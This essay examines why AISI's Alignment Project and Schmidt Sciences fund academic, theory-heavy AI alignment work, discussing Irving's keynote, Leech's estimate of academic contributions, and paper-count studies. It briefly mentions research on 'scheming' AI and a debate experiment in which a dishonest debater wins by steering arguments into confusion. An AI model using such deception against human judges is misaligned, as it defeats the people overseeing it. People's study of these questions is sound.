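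Some outsiders agree with the diagnosis and extend it to safety research itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language research of 50 years ago. The paper's writers fear that a small group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Schmidt Sciences asks applicants to show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure, as a funder with that worry would.

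This explanation also fits the exclusion of stand-alone jailbreak hunting, which produces many numbers but few general findings. A funder that wanted to build a science would also leave some room for conceptual work, because a young science needs definitions. Schmidt Sciences describes its questions as "not exhaustive" and accepts proposals that don't exactly match any of them, provided they clearly advance the scientific aim.

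But the wish for a science can't explain the requirement for a charitable host. The engineer from Leeds could run a scientific experiment in her spare room, and Schmidt Sciences let independent researchers compete in the joint call on systems of many agents. The wish for a science also doesn't explain AI2050 very well. According to Schmidt Sciences in 2025, Eric Schmidt's case for those fellowships is that AI is "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity. That is a reason to fund chemists and historians as well as people who study how models fail.

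### Recruiting other disciplines

AISI's fullest account of its motives comes from a keynote that Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, gave in October 2025 at a conference for the Alignment Project. Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote it up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment research, most of it on a handful of approaches. He drew hope from theoretical computer science, where a single idea has sometimes made an apparently impossible problem easy. Public-key cryptography, which protects online payments, depends on the discovery that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Since few disciplines have tried alignment, Irving thought a newcomer might have a better chance of finding such an idea in alignment than in a mature field.

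Irving then argued that researchers are motivated by well-posed problems, so people who want experts to work on alignment should describe the problems in the language of each expert's discipline. This argument explains much of the Alignment Project's agenda, which has a separate page for complexity theorists. Irving wanted to make the problem legible to applicants, whereas discussions of legibility usually concern whether a funder can understand an applicant.

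In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the project wanted more theorists working on safety, including people new to it. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he called the approach "a bit of a hack", because nobody had yet applied all the knowledge of these fields to the problem. At the project's launch, according to the UK government, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences also spoke of attracting "brilliant minds from other fields".

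This explanation predicts the awards to economists, statisticians and a physicist. Most complexity theorists have academic jobs, so it also explains why so many winners work at universities, without assuming that AISI values universities for their own sake.

Irving's reasoning should have left more room for conceptual work than AISI's rules did. He described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable AI system exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so one weak point can be fatal. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to settle there, so developers can make some mistakes without disaster. Irving did not know which world we are in, and the keynote described sharpening the questions that would tell them apart as "high-leverage work". That work is conceptual, but an applicant who proposed it would still have had to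 meet AISI's requirement for a defined methodology and expected outcomes.

### Whether academics were already helping

People in the AI safety community had argued for years about how much academics contribute. Gavin Leech's July 2020 post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* questioned the usual claim that hardly anyone works on AI safety. The counts behind that claim left out academics whose ordinary research might also help, for example by making AI systems more robust or easier to inspect. The post won one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's monthly forum prizes.

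Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then multiplied that number by the share of their work that was relevant to the long-term problem:

relevant share = (*C* × *k* × *t*) + (*S* × *t*)

Here *C* is the share of research that makes AI more capable, *k* the part of it that also helps with short-term safety, *S* the share that is directly about short-term safety, and *t* the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. With invented values of 90% for *C*, 5% for *k*, 2% for *S* and 10% for *t*, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 people. Leech discounted such work by 80% because the researchers were not trying to solve alignment. That leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers, close to the roughly 110 who appeared in a 2019 roundup of AI safety publications, most of them in or near the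 effective altruism movement.

The estimate depends heavily on *t*. If only 1% of short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem, the estimate falls from 117 researchers to 12. Leech had little confidence in the particular numbers but was confident that the contribution was notable.

The first reply came from a commenter called Buck, apparently Buck Shlegeris, who now advises the Alignment Project. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment needs people deliberately trying to solve it, and that researchers in the effective altruism community had done roughly 70% of the work by value. He also said Leech's own examples weakened his case, because Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then conceded that two results from the community in 2019 alone seemed more significant.

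Shlegeris's objection concerned academics who help by accident. It has much less force against a program that pays a cryptographer to work on alignment itself, which may be why he could doubt Leech's estimate and still support the Alignment Project. (He has not, as far as is publicly known, linked the two.)

A later post on the same forum, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, urged the community to make AI safety a respected academic field with more peer-reviewed papers and fewer independent researchers. One commenter agreed that well-defined problems "legible to journals" and grant reviewers would be great, but objected that wanting such problems does not create them. The commenter also warned against endowing professorships in AI safety, because universities might take the money and relabel what their professors were already doing. A grant for a particular professor's project is easier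 to judge. Another reader suggested that the community state the problems and leave academics to solve them, much as AISI later did with its agenda.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) measured academic interest in AI safety by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300). Silva counted papers by conference, not by employer, so the growth includes work by company researchers as well as academics. Silva's main concern is what this research leaves out. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% rely on automated metrics and only eight mention race.

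According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), six American universities produced 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from 2020 to March 2025, while five leading companies produced 383. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for such work than any of the universities. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed AI safety research, finds that this research addresses a wide range of risks, many of them unrelated to human extinction.

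Leech was therefore right that academic work on safety would grow, at least if safety is defined broadly. But these studies count papers and citations, so they don't settle his dispute with Shlegeris over how much ordinary research would help with systems far more capable than today's.

### Gaps that others leave

Michael Belinsky, who led the AI Safety Science program at Schmidt Sciences, called the field "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government", according to the Siebel School's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. In its announcement of the Alignment Project, Schmidt Sciences called the problems "understudied" and the recipients "academic researchers". AISI told alignment researchers that it had chosen areas their community underrated.

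All of these statements claim that the chosen work is neglected. The claim that established funders already cover everything else is stronger, and Belinsky's remark counts against it, because he thought philanthropists were giving too little to the whole field. Established funders were spending little on technical alignment when the Alignment Project began, and independent and conceptual researchers were not so well funded that a new funder could justifiably ignore them.

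AISI did not consistently avoid crowded subjects, which suggests that the newer funders weren't mainly looking for gaps. When AISI's £15 million Alignment Project launched, Transformer reported that one of its partners, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, already had a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, that also looks for mathematical assurances about AI. The Alignment Project also covers interpretability, a popular subject with companies and safety non-profits, whereas Schmidt Sciences kept it out of its main call and funded it through a narrow pilot.

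The Systemic Safety Grants fit the explanation better. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Companies concentrate on testing models before release and have commercial reasons not to publicise failures afterwards. A government that pays researchers to study AI in hospitals and power grids is funding work that those companies are unlikely to do.

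### Accounting for public money

British government grants normally involve open competition and checks on the recipient, and each department's most senior official answers to Parliament for its spending. An official who paid a stranger with no accounts would struggle to justify the payment if the money disappeared. This explains much of what the engineer from Leeds faced at AISI, including the registration number, the financial checks and the payments in arrears.

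Having to account for public money wouldn't make a funder dislike theory. An auditor can confirm that a university spent a grant on the salaries it promised, whether the researchers proved theorems or ran experiments. An official can also defend an unsuccessful project if independent experts approved it, because the official's duty was to choose properly, not to guarantee a discovery. Irving told the Alignment Conference that there was a real chance none of the project's bets would work. He could hardly have said that if the government expected every grant to succeed.

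When ministers launched the project, they talked about results rather than auditors. The UK government presented alignment as a way to protect the public and to reduce the lack of trust that holds back AI adoption. It also promised growth and better public services. These aims may help explain why AISI wants "actionable" proposals, but requiring every lead applicant to have an employer does not advance them.

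The Advanced Research and Invention Agency also spends public money, but it has accepted proposals from people without an organisation. Parliament designed it to take risks and exempted it from some of the usual rules, including freedom of information law. So AISI probably requires a host organisation because of ordinary departmental procedure, not because it spends public money. Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropy, also requires a host, but American tax law is the more likely reason there.

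### Who can judge the work

The newer funders may rely on professors and reviewers because they lack people who can assess unusual research. Belinsky's career gives this idea some support. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*, he previously worked at a consultancy for foundations and non-profits, and before that co-founded an organisation that designs impact bonds, which tie payment for social programs to their results. He would presumably want technical advice before choosing between two proposals for detecting deception.

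One director's background is weak evidence about the rest of the staff, however, and the 2026 agenda shows a good knowledge of the technical literature. Schmidt Sciences also refuses to read letters of support, which a funder that wanted to rely on universities' judgement would surely have read first.

The explanation fits AISI even less well. AISI had about 100 technical staff, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. AISI's own staff also did the first round of selection and turned to outside experts only at the next stage.

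The newer funders may not know their applicants personally, whereas many grantmakers in the AI safety community know theirs or know someone who does. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to pick someone he already knows, because he has to vet everyone else. A worldwide competition cannot rely on personal connections, but it can easily check an applicant's employer and list of papers instead. This explains why AISI asks for a track record, though not why it would insist on a job contract.

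### The tastes of scientists

Irving's background closely matches the Alignment Project's agenda. He told The Cognitive Revolution that as a student he disliked statistics and preferred subjects with firm theory. He worked on computational physics and geometry, then moved into machine learning after concluding that precise theory alone would not be enough. Much of his later work, including the debate method, applied intuitions from complexity theory to AI.

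That work also showed him the limits of theory. The original debate proposal assumed that the models could answer every question. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could win by steering the argument somewhere so confusing that nobody knew the answer. Irving said he and his colleagues had not anticipated this in theory. Someone with that experience might well put theorems and experiments in the same program.

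His advisers had similar inclinations. Five of the seven are professors. In statements that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published, the two theoretical computer scientists among them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project for seeking "provable guarantees". AISI may have chosen them because it already wanted such guarantees, so their views are weak evidence that they influenced it.

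Irving's departure from government is better evidence. Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, and Reed's summary says that Resolution, Irving's new non-profit, is pursuing "a portfolio of neglected research bets". Resolution works on much the same theory as the Alignment Project, but with Coefficient Giving's money. If public accountability had produced the interest in theory, that interest would probably not have continued at a private organisation with an effective altruist funder.

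At Schmidt Sciences the link is harder to trace. Its founder and AI2050's other co-chair both made their careers in technology, yet the program has funded philosophers. Belinsky has experience with payment by results, and the funder similarly releases money for large projects year by year as teams make progress, but many funders pay in instalments.

### Distance from effective altruism

There is no known direct evidence that Schmidt Sciences or AISI set out to distance itself from effective altruism. Neither gives this as a reason for its choices in its calls or announcements, and neither do its staff in interviews and talks. This doesn't prove much, since officials have reason to be careful. Asked on The Cognitive Revolution how likely a catastrophe was, Irving declined to give a number because he was a civil servant. He would be unlikely to criticise a movement that some of his partners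 belonged to.

The AI safety movement's reputation may have influenced the newer funders, though the evidence is circumstantial. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard alignment researchers with the suspicion they have for "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The movement's reputation worsened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, collapsed amid fraud. AI2050 had started nine months earlier, so the scandal cannot explain why the Schmidts chose professors, but it could have influenced AISI, which dates from 2023.

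Both funders have acted in ways that don't fit a wish to keep their distance from the AI safety movement. Schmidt Sciences advertised on LessWrong and gave Adam Gleave a fellowship, while AISI took money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advice from Shlegeris. A milder version remains plausible, in which the funders welcome people from the movement but present their programs in terms that sceptical professors will accept. But AISI would have presented its program this way just to recruit people from other disciplines, so the two explanations would lead to almost the same conduct.

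A funder can also object to how a community checks research without objecting to its beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes making claims "legible and challengeable by outsiders", with public documentation that anyone can verify.

AISI could test the stronger version from its own records by comparing applicants that outside reviewers scored similarly. If non-profits with ties to effective altruism won funding less often than universities, that would be the first direct sign that AISI was avoiding the movement.
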